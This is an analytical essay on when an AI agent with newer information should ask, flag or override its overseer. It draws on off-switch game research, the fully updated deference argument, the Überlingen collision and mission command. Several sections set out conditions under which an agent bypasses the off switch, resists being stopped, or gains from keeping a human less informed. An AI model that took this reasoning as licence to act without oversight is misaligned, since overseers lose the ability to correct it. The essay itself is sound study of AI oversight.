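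Real people get worse at answering requests when they have to do it often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can request permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but this proves little by itself because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them refused a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

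The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated check. Still, the drop during a session is what habituation would produce, so the calculation should include *r*, the chance that the engineer notices a real problem when asked. Asking then prevents an expected loss of *prC* instead of *pC*, so it beats complying only when *p* is above *a*/(*rC*). When *a* is 2, that threshold is 2% for a perfectly attentive engineer, 12% if *r* is 17%, and 40% if *r* is 5%.

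Following the original rule could produce this inattention, because the agent would ask at a probability of 3%, where 97 of every 100 questions are unnecessary. A better value for *a* would include the harm that each question does to later answers. Better questions may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but 3% of its permission requests, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge. However, they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

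The chance of a wrong answer also lowers the upper limit. Nadeem Shaikh's formula for handing a task to a stronger model allows for the chance that the stronger model is wrong. In this example, a 10% chance of a wrong answer that leads to a loss of 80 would raise the expected loss from asking from 2 to 10 and lower the limit for overriding from 97.5% to 87.5%. An agent will therefore override its overseer more readily if it thinks they are unreliable, which is awkward because the agent makes that assessment itself.

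### Many copies making the same mistake

Thousands of copies of a model can face the same kind of instruction at once, for example after a software company renames a command. Suppose 1,000 copies override their overseers, each with an 80% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, about 200 will be wrong, for a total loss of 16,000. If they all reason identically from the same outdated fact, there is an 80% chance that none will be wrong and a 20% chance that all 1,000 will be, for a total loss of 80,000.

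The expected cost is 16,000 either way, so the rule treats the two situations alike, even though they differ if the damage compounds. One agent that wrongly moves a website to a backup provider causes a minor problem, but 1,000 doing so in the same minute could overload the provider. The right *W* for each copy therefore depends on what the other copies are doing, which it can't see. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising the general problem, in which a shared decision rule looks best to each user but its correlated failures leave everyone worse off.

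Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in their errors.

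Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how surprising such figures are depends on what one would expect of independent models, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Shared errors are still a practical problem, though. If the server agent consults a second AI and each is wrong 20% of the time, both will be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 20% if they aren't. Paging B instead gives the agent a check from someone who doesn't share the models' training.

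### Calculation or a fixed rule?

A developer could avoid many of these problems by giving the agent a fixed rule, such as "flag any dated evidence against an instruction, hold if the step is hard to undo, and never override". When the engineer is at the keyboard, this rule loses only 0.4 if the agent's 98% estimate is accurate, and saves 14 if the true figure is 80%. Engineers can also predict what the agent will do, and a forged log entry can't trick it into overriding them.

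Moral philosophers have had a similar debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes the view that people should choose rules for their good consequences and then judge acts by those rules. It quotes George Berkeley's 1712 statement that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that anyone who cares about consequences should make most decisions by rules. But he notes that people who still judge each act by its own results may have to tell someone to follow the best rule and then call the resulting act wrong. The same problem arises when an agent obeys "never override" while correctly believing that an override would prevent harm.

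*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) examines a defence of deferring that doesn't depend on who is right in a particular case. According to this defence, the agent's belief may be justified, but an agent built to defer still does better than any available alternative. The reply is that always deferring would no longer be the best policy if developers could build an AI that stood firm only when it had good reason to. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the evidence on models' self-estimates suggests they haven't yet done so reliably.

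Fixed rules do badly when asking causes a large loss or when their author didn't foresee the situation. If asking carries a loss of 30 and a well-calibrated agent is 98% sure, "never override" leads to an expected loss of 30 instead of 1.6, unless a hold is available. Under a rule that keeps traffic on A until the engineer confirms the move, the site would go down if A lost power at 14:15. A bad rule also fails in every copy of the agent at once, although people can read it and correct it in one place.

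A rule also doesn't remove the need to weigh the possible outcomes. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two limits themselves, and noted that any choice of limits implies a judgement about how good or bad each outcome is. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, which model did best depended on how much worse the evaluator considered asking too little than asking too much.

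Calculating makes the most sense when the agent is choosing how to check, because a poor choice between asking, testing B and trying 1% of the traffic loses only a few units, or 30 if the agent calls the engineer out of a meeting. Fixed rules make more sense for steps that are hard to undo, whether the agent would be obeying or overriding. Claude Code's automated check works roughly this way. It evaluates most actions case by case, but Anthropic designed it never to approve some of them, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

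## Does an AI that knows more still have reason to let itself be stopped?

The earlier calculation treated weakened oversight as a loss, *T*, that someone has to estimate. Researchers have also asked when an agent that wants only what its overseer wants would choose to let the overseer stop it. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, the agent always has reason to allow this. The answer is less simple when the agent has read a log entry the overseer hasn't seen.

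### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where a negative *U* means harm. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's benefit, but only the human knows *U*. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or stops it.

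| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the human's decision gives the robot information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for that decision, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

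Suppose the server agent could free up space by deleting some old backups. Deleting them is worth 10 if the engineer no longer wants them and −10 if the engineer does, and the agent is 60% sure they are unwanted. Deleting them without asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Waiting for the engineer's decision is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because the engineer allows the deletion when it helps and stops it when it would do harm.

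The agent gains from waiting only if the engineer's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, for example because lightning cut the power, the agent would have no reason to wait.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Real people don't always choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The next table extends the backup example to an engineer who sometimes makes the wrong decision.

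| Agent's confidence that deleting is right | Act | Wait, engineer never errs | Wait, engineer errs 10% of the time | Wait, engineer errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 |

As the agent becomes surer, it gains less by waiting for the engineer, even one who is never wrong. If the engineer is sometimes wrong, an agent that is sure enough does better by acting. Since a mistake in either direction is equally bad here, the agent should wait when the engineer is less likely than the agent to be wrong.

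*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) compares acting without asking with waiting for the human's decision, for any beliefs the agent has and any human error rates. Waiting loses value when the human stops a good action, and the expected loss is the chance that the action is good, times its average benefit if good, times the chance that the human stops a good action. Waiting gains value when the human stops a bad action, and the expected gain is the chance that the action is bad, times its average harm if bad, times the chance that the human stops a bad action. The agent should act without asking only if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain and acting is better than doing nothing.

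Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the engineer no longer wants the backups. Deleting them would gain 10 units if the agent is right and do 50 units of harm if it is wrong. The engineer errs 20% of the time. Waiting for the engineer's decision loses an expected 0.9 × 10 × 0.2, or 1.8 units, because the engineer sometimes blocks a good deletion. It gains 0.1 × 50 × 0.8, or 4 units, because the engineer usually blocks a harmful one. The agent should therefore wait, even though the engineer is wrong twice as often, because the engineer can prevent the worst outcome.

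Wängberg and colleagues let the overseer's error rate differ between good and bad actions, which matters when the overseer's information is outdated. Suppose the agent asks only "Shall I move the traffic to B now?" An engineer who believes the 09:00 report will say yes whether B is full or empty. That engineer approves every move, good or bad, so waiting is worth exactly as much as acting. The agent gains by waiting only if it also mentions the disk, because the engineer's answer can then depend on B's actual state.

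Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact limit for this case. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ at 2 and β at 1, the agent waits when μ is between −2 and 2. Halving the agent's uncertainty narrows that range to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the human is twice as erratic instead, the range is −1 to 1.

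In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more and help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. This is a reason for developers not to make an agent as uncertain as possible just so that it always waits.

### Learning from orders

In the off-switch game, the human approves or stops what the robot proposes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead considers a human who gives a series of orders, most of them good but some mistaken. It compares a robot that obeys every order with one that uses the orders as evidence of what the human values, then does whatever seems best by those values.

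A robot that learns from a human's orders does at least as well on average in every round as one that always obeys, provided its model of the human is correct. Always obeying is the best policy only if the human never errs. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only orders to take the best action. It learns more slowly from a more erratic human, but eventually gains more by disobeying them.

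The result changes when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues described each action by a list of features that might affect how much the human likes it. In simulations where the robot's list was incomplete, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When its list included irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

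The features in this study represent things people value, but a missing fact could mislead an agent in the same way. If the engineer orders the traffic moved because server A will lose power at 14:15, an agent that doesn't consider A's power supply may think a sensible order is a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. One of their robots looks for the values that best explain its orders. Some set of values can explain almost any single order, so if the robot considers each order separately, it should agree with almost all of them. In the test, it obeyed its first ten orders while checking how many it would have refused. If it would have refused more than a few, it concluded that its model was incomplete and kept obeying. This improved its results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

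"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make robots err on the side of obedience. An AI that can't explain an order should treat this partly as evidence that its own picture of the situation may be wrong.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in these models knows what the robot needs to learn. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information, which makes it the closest formal model of the server story. The game starts in a random state of the world, and the human and the AI each observe part of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human allows the action or stops it. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether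 the action goes ahead.

In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has code for the job that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Payoff of running legacy code | Payoff of running modern code |
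|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, the code has an even chance of yielding +3 or −5, an average of −1, so the person stops it. On version 2.0, it has an even chance of yielding −1 or +5, an average of +2, so the person allows it. Across the four combinations, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.

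The AI and the person do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The person knows this plan, so when the AI waits, the person can tell that the code is modern. The person then stops the code from running on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff is now (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does better.

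So the AI sometimes bypasses the off switch even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same result. This happens because the person can't tell legacy code from modern code and would stop both on version 1.0, where legacy code is worth 3. If the person follows this plan, an AI with legacy code gets an average of 1 by acting and −0.5 by waiting.

If the AI could tell the person "legacy" or "modern", the person could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average payoff of 2, and the AI could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is among the best plans if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI knows.

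Conversely, if the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it can do equally well by never waiting for the human. When both sides can tell each other everything, either could decide with the same payoff, so the model doesn't determine which of them should have the final say.

### More information can mean less waiting

Giving the human or the AI more information, or more messages to send, can't lower the best result they could achieve together, because they could ignore the addition and keep to their old plan. But the new best plan may leave the human with fewer decisions.

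Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file example, which has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code.

| Operating system | Payoff of running code A | Payoff of running code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to wait for the person's decision on both types of code. The person stops the code on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and allows it on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1.

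If the person can see the full version number, they can stop code B on version 1.0, where it does the most damage, and still allow it on version 1.1. But they can't see which code the AI has, and the same choices would be wrong for code A on both versions. The best plan is therefore for the AI to run code A without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the AI waits half as often.

Withholding information from the AI can also make it wait less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an AI fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. When the AI can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits if there are few or some. When it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only if there are few. Developers therefore can't rely on withholding information to make an AI more deferential.

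A channel that carries only a little information can have the same effect. The table below adapts an example by Garber and colleagues, with slightly different numbers to avoid a tie. The AI sees X, Y or Z, the human sees 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Human sees | Payoff if the AI sees X | Payoff if the AI sees Y | Payoff if the AI sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
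| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

If the AI can't send messages, the best plan is for it always to wait and for the human to allow the action only in situation 4, which gives an average payoff of 5. If the AI can send one of two messages, it should use them to distinguish X from Y, where the wrong choice does the most harm, which leaves no message for Z. Using Y's message for Z as well would give an average of 6.5, but acting on Z without asking gives about 6.6. With a third message, the AI can go back to always waiting, and the average rises to about 6.9.

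For the server agent, this is a further reason to name the empty disk instead of raising a general alarm.

All of this assumes that the human draws the right conclusion when the AI waits. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusion from the waiting. Giving this person more information can lower the payoff, so an AI could have an incentive to keep them less informed.

### What if the AI's private information is outdated?

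These results rest on strong assumptions. The human and the AI share one payoff, asking the human doesn't lower that payoff, the game lasts a single round, and both know the rules and the probabilities. Both also follow the best joint plan, which can be very hard to compute in larger games. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may be rare in practice. They add that a payoff may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the plan with the highest payoff isn't always desirable.

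In the partially observable game, an AI's observations can be unreliable as long as the AI knows how unreliable they are. Outdated information causes trouble when the AI treats it as current. Suppose the AI in the first file example has seen legacy code, but there is a probability *q* that someone has since replaced it with modern code. On average, running the code is worth 1 − *q* and waiting is worth 3*q* − 0.5. Waiting has this value because the person takes it as a sign of modern code and lets the code run only on version 2.0.

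Acting is therefore better only if *q* is below 37.5%. If *q* is 60%, acting is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 1.3. An AI that assumes nothing has changed will run the code anyway, and its calculation will look correct.

This mistake is hard to catch because the AI bypasses the person whenever it relies on its private information. The person may know that someone has replaced the code but gets no chance to mention it. The same would happen if the engineer had already heard about the 13:30 restoration and the server agent acted on the 11:30 entry without asking.

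The AI's outdated information can also mislead the human. If the AI waits because it saw modern code, but someone has since switched to legacy code, the human will wrongly conclude from the AI's waiting that the code is still modern. If the human has version 1.0, they will then stop code that would have worked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say in a footnote that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may need an off switch, because it may lack a key fact that the human has. For example, an agent that has learned someone's preferences may still not know what has changed on a disk since it last checked.

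### Several agents with one overseer

An agent that would wait for a human's decision if it were the only agent may not wait when other agents are involved. In an example by Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either of them. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a small profit and the other's to make a small loss. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to let the manager decide.

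When both campaigns are possible, the manager might run only one, and each agent expects a loss if it's the other's. Running both would reduce that loss because the campaigns share a budget, so each agent launches its own without asking. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but even a small departure from this can make the agents stop waiting. Their agents can't talk to each other, so they can't find out whose forecast is out of date.

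### When the AI has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to wait only while it is unsure. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, see this as a serious weakness and call it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as MIRI's reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors.

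The argument has four steps:

1. An uncertain agent lets people stop it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't.
2. The agent can learn what they know by watching them.
3. Once it has learned all it can, their decision to stop it tells it nothing new, so it has no further reason to let them.
4. An agent that foresees this may resist being stopped now, so that it can finish learning and then pursue the goal itself.

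Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about the goal only from how the human uses the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act.

One response is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer, since stopping it would usually be a mistake. But an agent could become certain of something false. A post on Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. More evidence would help it choose a colour but never lead it to ask whether people wanted the paperclips. Milli and colleagues' robot with missing features has a milder form of the same fault.

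Change over time weakens the third step, because an agent that has learned everything available in June may be missing something important by December. Suppose it is 97% sure that an action is right and the engineer errs 5% of the time. If wrongly acting and wrongly waiting are equally bad, it should act. But if there is a 10% chance that a later change has made the action harmful, its confidence should fall to about 87%, and it should wait.

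So an agent that correctly allows for the age of its information will become less certain, which gives it a reason to defer. Elbadry and colleagues found that current models' confidence is a poor guide to which facts have changed, so these models can't be relied on to make this allowance. An agent with the same fault would stop deferring when it was confident, even if its information was old.

### Deferring by commitment

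The alternative is to base deference on a commitment, so that the agent lets people stop it however sure it is that they are wrong. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude models to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, even if something has convinced them that ethics requires otherwise.

Agrawal and colleagues cite a formal version of this idea that uses "lexicographic" objectives, which rank an agent's goals in strict order. The agent compares its options by the first goal and considers the second only to break a tie. If the first goal is to let people stop it, no benefit to the task can outweigh that. Agrawal and colleagues say this approach provides provable guarantees, even over several steps and with private information on each side.

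An agent can keep a commitment to let itself be stopped without knowing whether its information is current. This is an advantage over relying on the agent's uncertainty, which protects the overseer only if the agent recognises that it might be wrong. The server agent could be completely convinced that B is empty and still let the engineer stop it from redirecting the traffic.

A committed agent will sometimes let people stop it even when it is right. In the first file example, an AI that always waits without explaining itself gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. But one that always waits and says which code it has gets 2, the highest possible. In that game, the commitment lowers the payoff only because the person lacks information, and the AI can fix that by telling them what it knows. Explaining won't help as much with a toddler, or with an engineer who doesn't read the message.

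An agent that commits to letting its overseer stop it at any time doesn't also have to carry out every instruction. If the engineer tells the server agent to wipe server A, and the agent has evidence that B is the empty one, it can wait and explain why without resisting shutdown. A shutdown can still do harm, for example by interrupting a restoration, so the engineer needs to know what the agent is doing before stopping it.

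## What do aviation, armies and the law do when a subordinate has newer information?

Aviation, armies and the law all have rules for when a subordinate with newer information may depart from an instruction. Pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system when it signals a climb or descent, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else. US soldiers must adapt when a plan no longer fits the situation, and people who legally act for others usually have to stop and report.

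### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minutes from cockpit recordings, radio traffic and radar data.

One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, which were flying at 36,000 feet. His colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated on night shifts for years. That left him covering two workstations and two radio frequencies. A delayed Airbus took up most of his attention because the phone line he needed to arrange its landing had failed. He also didn't realise that the radar system's visual collision warning was off because of maintenance work. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision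 and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers and uses signals from other aircraft. Its traffic advisories alert pilots to nearby aircraft, and its resolution advisories direct them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

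| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS announces "climb, climb". The Boeing's announces "descend, descend", and its captain begins to descend about two seconds later. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
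| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's TCAS announces "increase descent", and the captain complies. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS announces "increase climb". The aircraft is still descending at about 1,800 feet a minute. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. "It says 'climb'," the copilot said, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU concluded that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's instruction hadn't come first, seven seconds before the advisory.

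The controller didn't know that TCAS had contradicted his instruction. When he repeated it, he added that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, ahead and to the right. The Boeing had left that altitude about five seconds earlier, so the altitude he gave was already becoming outdated. He also gave the wrong direction, since the Boeing was on the left. He then assumed the problem was solved and turned back to the Airbus. The busy frequency delayed the Boeing crew's report of their descent. When they made it, both pilots spoke at once, and a call from the Airbus drowned out the rest.

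The controller's instruction might still have worked. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing had the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Überlingen is therefore weak evidence that machines judge better than people, and much stronger evidence that everyone involved needs to know beforehand which instruction takes priority.

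The Tupolev's crew had no clear answer to that question. Their operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but it also called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid for when the crew had no contact with a controller. The BFU listed incomplete and contradictory rules among the causes, along with the late instruction and the staffing in Zurich.

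### An override with limits

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization require pilots to follow resolution advisories even against a controller. The rule now in force in Britain is UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, where ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS. It has four main steps:

1. Pilots follow the advisory immediately, even against the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.
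2. They change their flight path no more than the advisory requires.
3. They tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.
4. When the conflict is over, they promptly return to the controller's instruction and report that they are doing so.

The controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". While the aircraft is manoeuvring, the controller is also not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller resumes that responsibility only after speaking with the pilot again, so both know when control has changed hands.

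Pilots have no such permission after a traffic advisory. According to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016), they must keep following the controller's instructions and should ask the controller if in doubt. They also may not manoeuvre in response to what they see on the traffic display. In the terms used for the server agent, pilots flag after a traffic advisory and override only after a resolution advisory.

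Several features make this override acceptable. The task is narrow, since TCAS only directs climbs and descents to avoid another aircraft. Its data is direct and almost current, refreshed every second according to *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*. The crew has only seconds to act, and at Überlingen the collision came 36 seconds after the advisory. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft, so a pilot who climbs when directed to descend defeats its logic. Regulators granted the authority in advance, and pilots and controllers know about it.

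The server agent has almost none of this. Its log entry is two and a half hours old, it has time to request a page from server B, and nothing coordinates its actions with a colleague who may be restoring the disk. Nobody has told the engineer that the agent might redirect the traffic.

People don't always follow even a clear rule. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied radar recordings from European airspace and found that pilots often don't follow advisories correctly. A summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, gives figures for 1,176 advisories. After eight seconds, pilots had reached the required climb or descent rate in 38% of cases by a strict method and 55% by a more lenient one. They were moving the wrong way in 34% of cases by the strict method and 1% by the lenient one.

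Much of that gap probably comes from aircraft that were, say, climbing when they had to descend, since the lenient method allowed for large changes. By twelve seconds the two methods nearly agreed, at 55% and 54%. Radar can't show why the remaining pilots fell short. One possible reason comes from EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation regulator, which warned that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they could see outside.

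These warnings still matter in daily air traffic. In July 2026, a Delta jet that had aborted its landing in Atlanta came close to another that was taking off, setting off alarms in both cockpits (Cooper, 2026, *Anti-collision alarms sound in the cockpits of two Delta planes*).

### How a junior pilot can object

The Tupolev's copilot twice drew attention to the TCAS advisory by repeating it, but nobody acted on it. He had no official duties on that flight and sat behind the pilots, away from the controls. The BFU noted that no one in the cockpit pointed out that TCAS had priority over the controller.

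Airlines teach crews graded challenge, in which a junior pilot begins with a question and becomes more direct if the captain doesn't respond. A common version, PACE, has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The copilot might have probed with "What is TCAS telling us to do?", alerted the captain with "It's telling us to climb and we're descending," challenged him with "TCAS has priority, so we need to climb," and finally given the emergency warning "Climb now!" He had 33 seconds from his first remark to the collision, so he would have needed to move through the steps quickly or skip some.

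It is hard to know whether training would have saved the Tupolev. None of its crew had practised whole flights together in a simulator, which is meant to build this kind of teamwork, while both Boeing pilots had done so regularly. But the Boeing pilots received no contradictory order, so their response doesn't show how they would have handled one.

Researchers have measured how pilots follow advisories better than how they challenge a captain. In the experiment in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. The *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots tend to react better in real events if their instructors don't warn them during training that an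 advisory is coming. Practice in challenging a captain may also need to come without warning, though neither study tested that.

### Orders that no longer fit

Armies face the controller's problem with longer delays, because an order may reach a unit after the battle has changed. When an order would take a long time to arrive, US Army regulations from 1905 advised commanders to avoid detailed instructions, stress the objective and leave the means open. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) sets out the current version of this approach, which grew partly from nineteenth-century Prussian reforms.

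Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the situation it should produce. This statement, called the commander's intent, sets the limits of what subordinates may do on their own. Within those limits, the Army requires them to exercise "disciplined initiative". They follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report when they can.

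Before acting, subordinates consider whether the action will further the commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If there is time, they try to tell the commander about the new situation and recommend a response. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to disappear, they must depart from their orders. When they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

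Pilots who are in doubt after a traffic advisory have to ask, whereas the Army prefers that soldiers act. Under its 1941 field regulations, neglecting an opportunity would bring harsher censure than an error of judgement. That preference makes sense where an enemy benefits from every delay. A company has much less reason to reward haste when its website can stay on server A for another five minutes.

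The doctrine also describes a routine for less urgent cases, in which subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander refuses. The server agent could likewise tell the engineer that it will leave the traffic on A while it tests B, and give the engineer a chance to object. The routine works only if the commander receives the report, and the Zurich controller never received one.

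The US Army illustrates initiative with the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from where they were supposed to land and form a buffer ahead of the main invasion. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and blocked roads. In some German reports, their numbers were ten times the true figure. The original plan was useless, but its purpose was clear, and almost any attack on the defenders served it. Many tasks leave less room for error. The Army also chose this story to promote its doctrine, so the example doesn't show how often initiative goes wrong.

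Mission command doctrine itself allows for closer control in some situations. In an air assault, for example, commanders give tighter orders for the flight in and the landing because those phases need precise timing. An article in War on the Rocks quotes critics who go further, Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi, who see mission command as only one answer to the question of control, "and not always the right one". It also cites Major Amos Fox, who argued that the amount of control should depend on the situation.

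Mission command also fails when commanders praise initiative but don't allow it. In the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, who led the Army's training command, acknowledged that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead. An article in War Room, an Army War College publication, also blames distrust and bureaucratic risk aversion at home bases, and suggests that no doctrine may be able to fix these problems. Soldiers have little reason to use initiative if they expect punishment for honest mistakes, so under the doctrine commanders accept such mistakes in training, before combat.

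### What an agent in law may do

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the US rules on agents in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Courts often cite the Restatement, although it isn't law.

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces with examples, gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense. A reasonable reading of an instruction also takes account of circumstances the agent has notice of, which can include changes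 the principal hasn't heard about.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains two further rules. Under section 8.09, agents must follow the principal's lawful instructions and act only within their authority. Under section 3.09, that authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the action.

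Suppose the engineer gives the order about server B to a human technician who has read the 11:30 log entry. The order is meant to keep the website running, so the technician can reasonably take it to mean "move the traffic to B if B can carry it". If the technician ought to conclude that the engineer wouldn't want the move after hearing about the empty disk, the technician no longer has authority to make it. That doesn't give the technician authority to use server C instead. Unless the engineer's wider instructions cover that, the technician should leave the traffic alone and report the problem.

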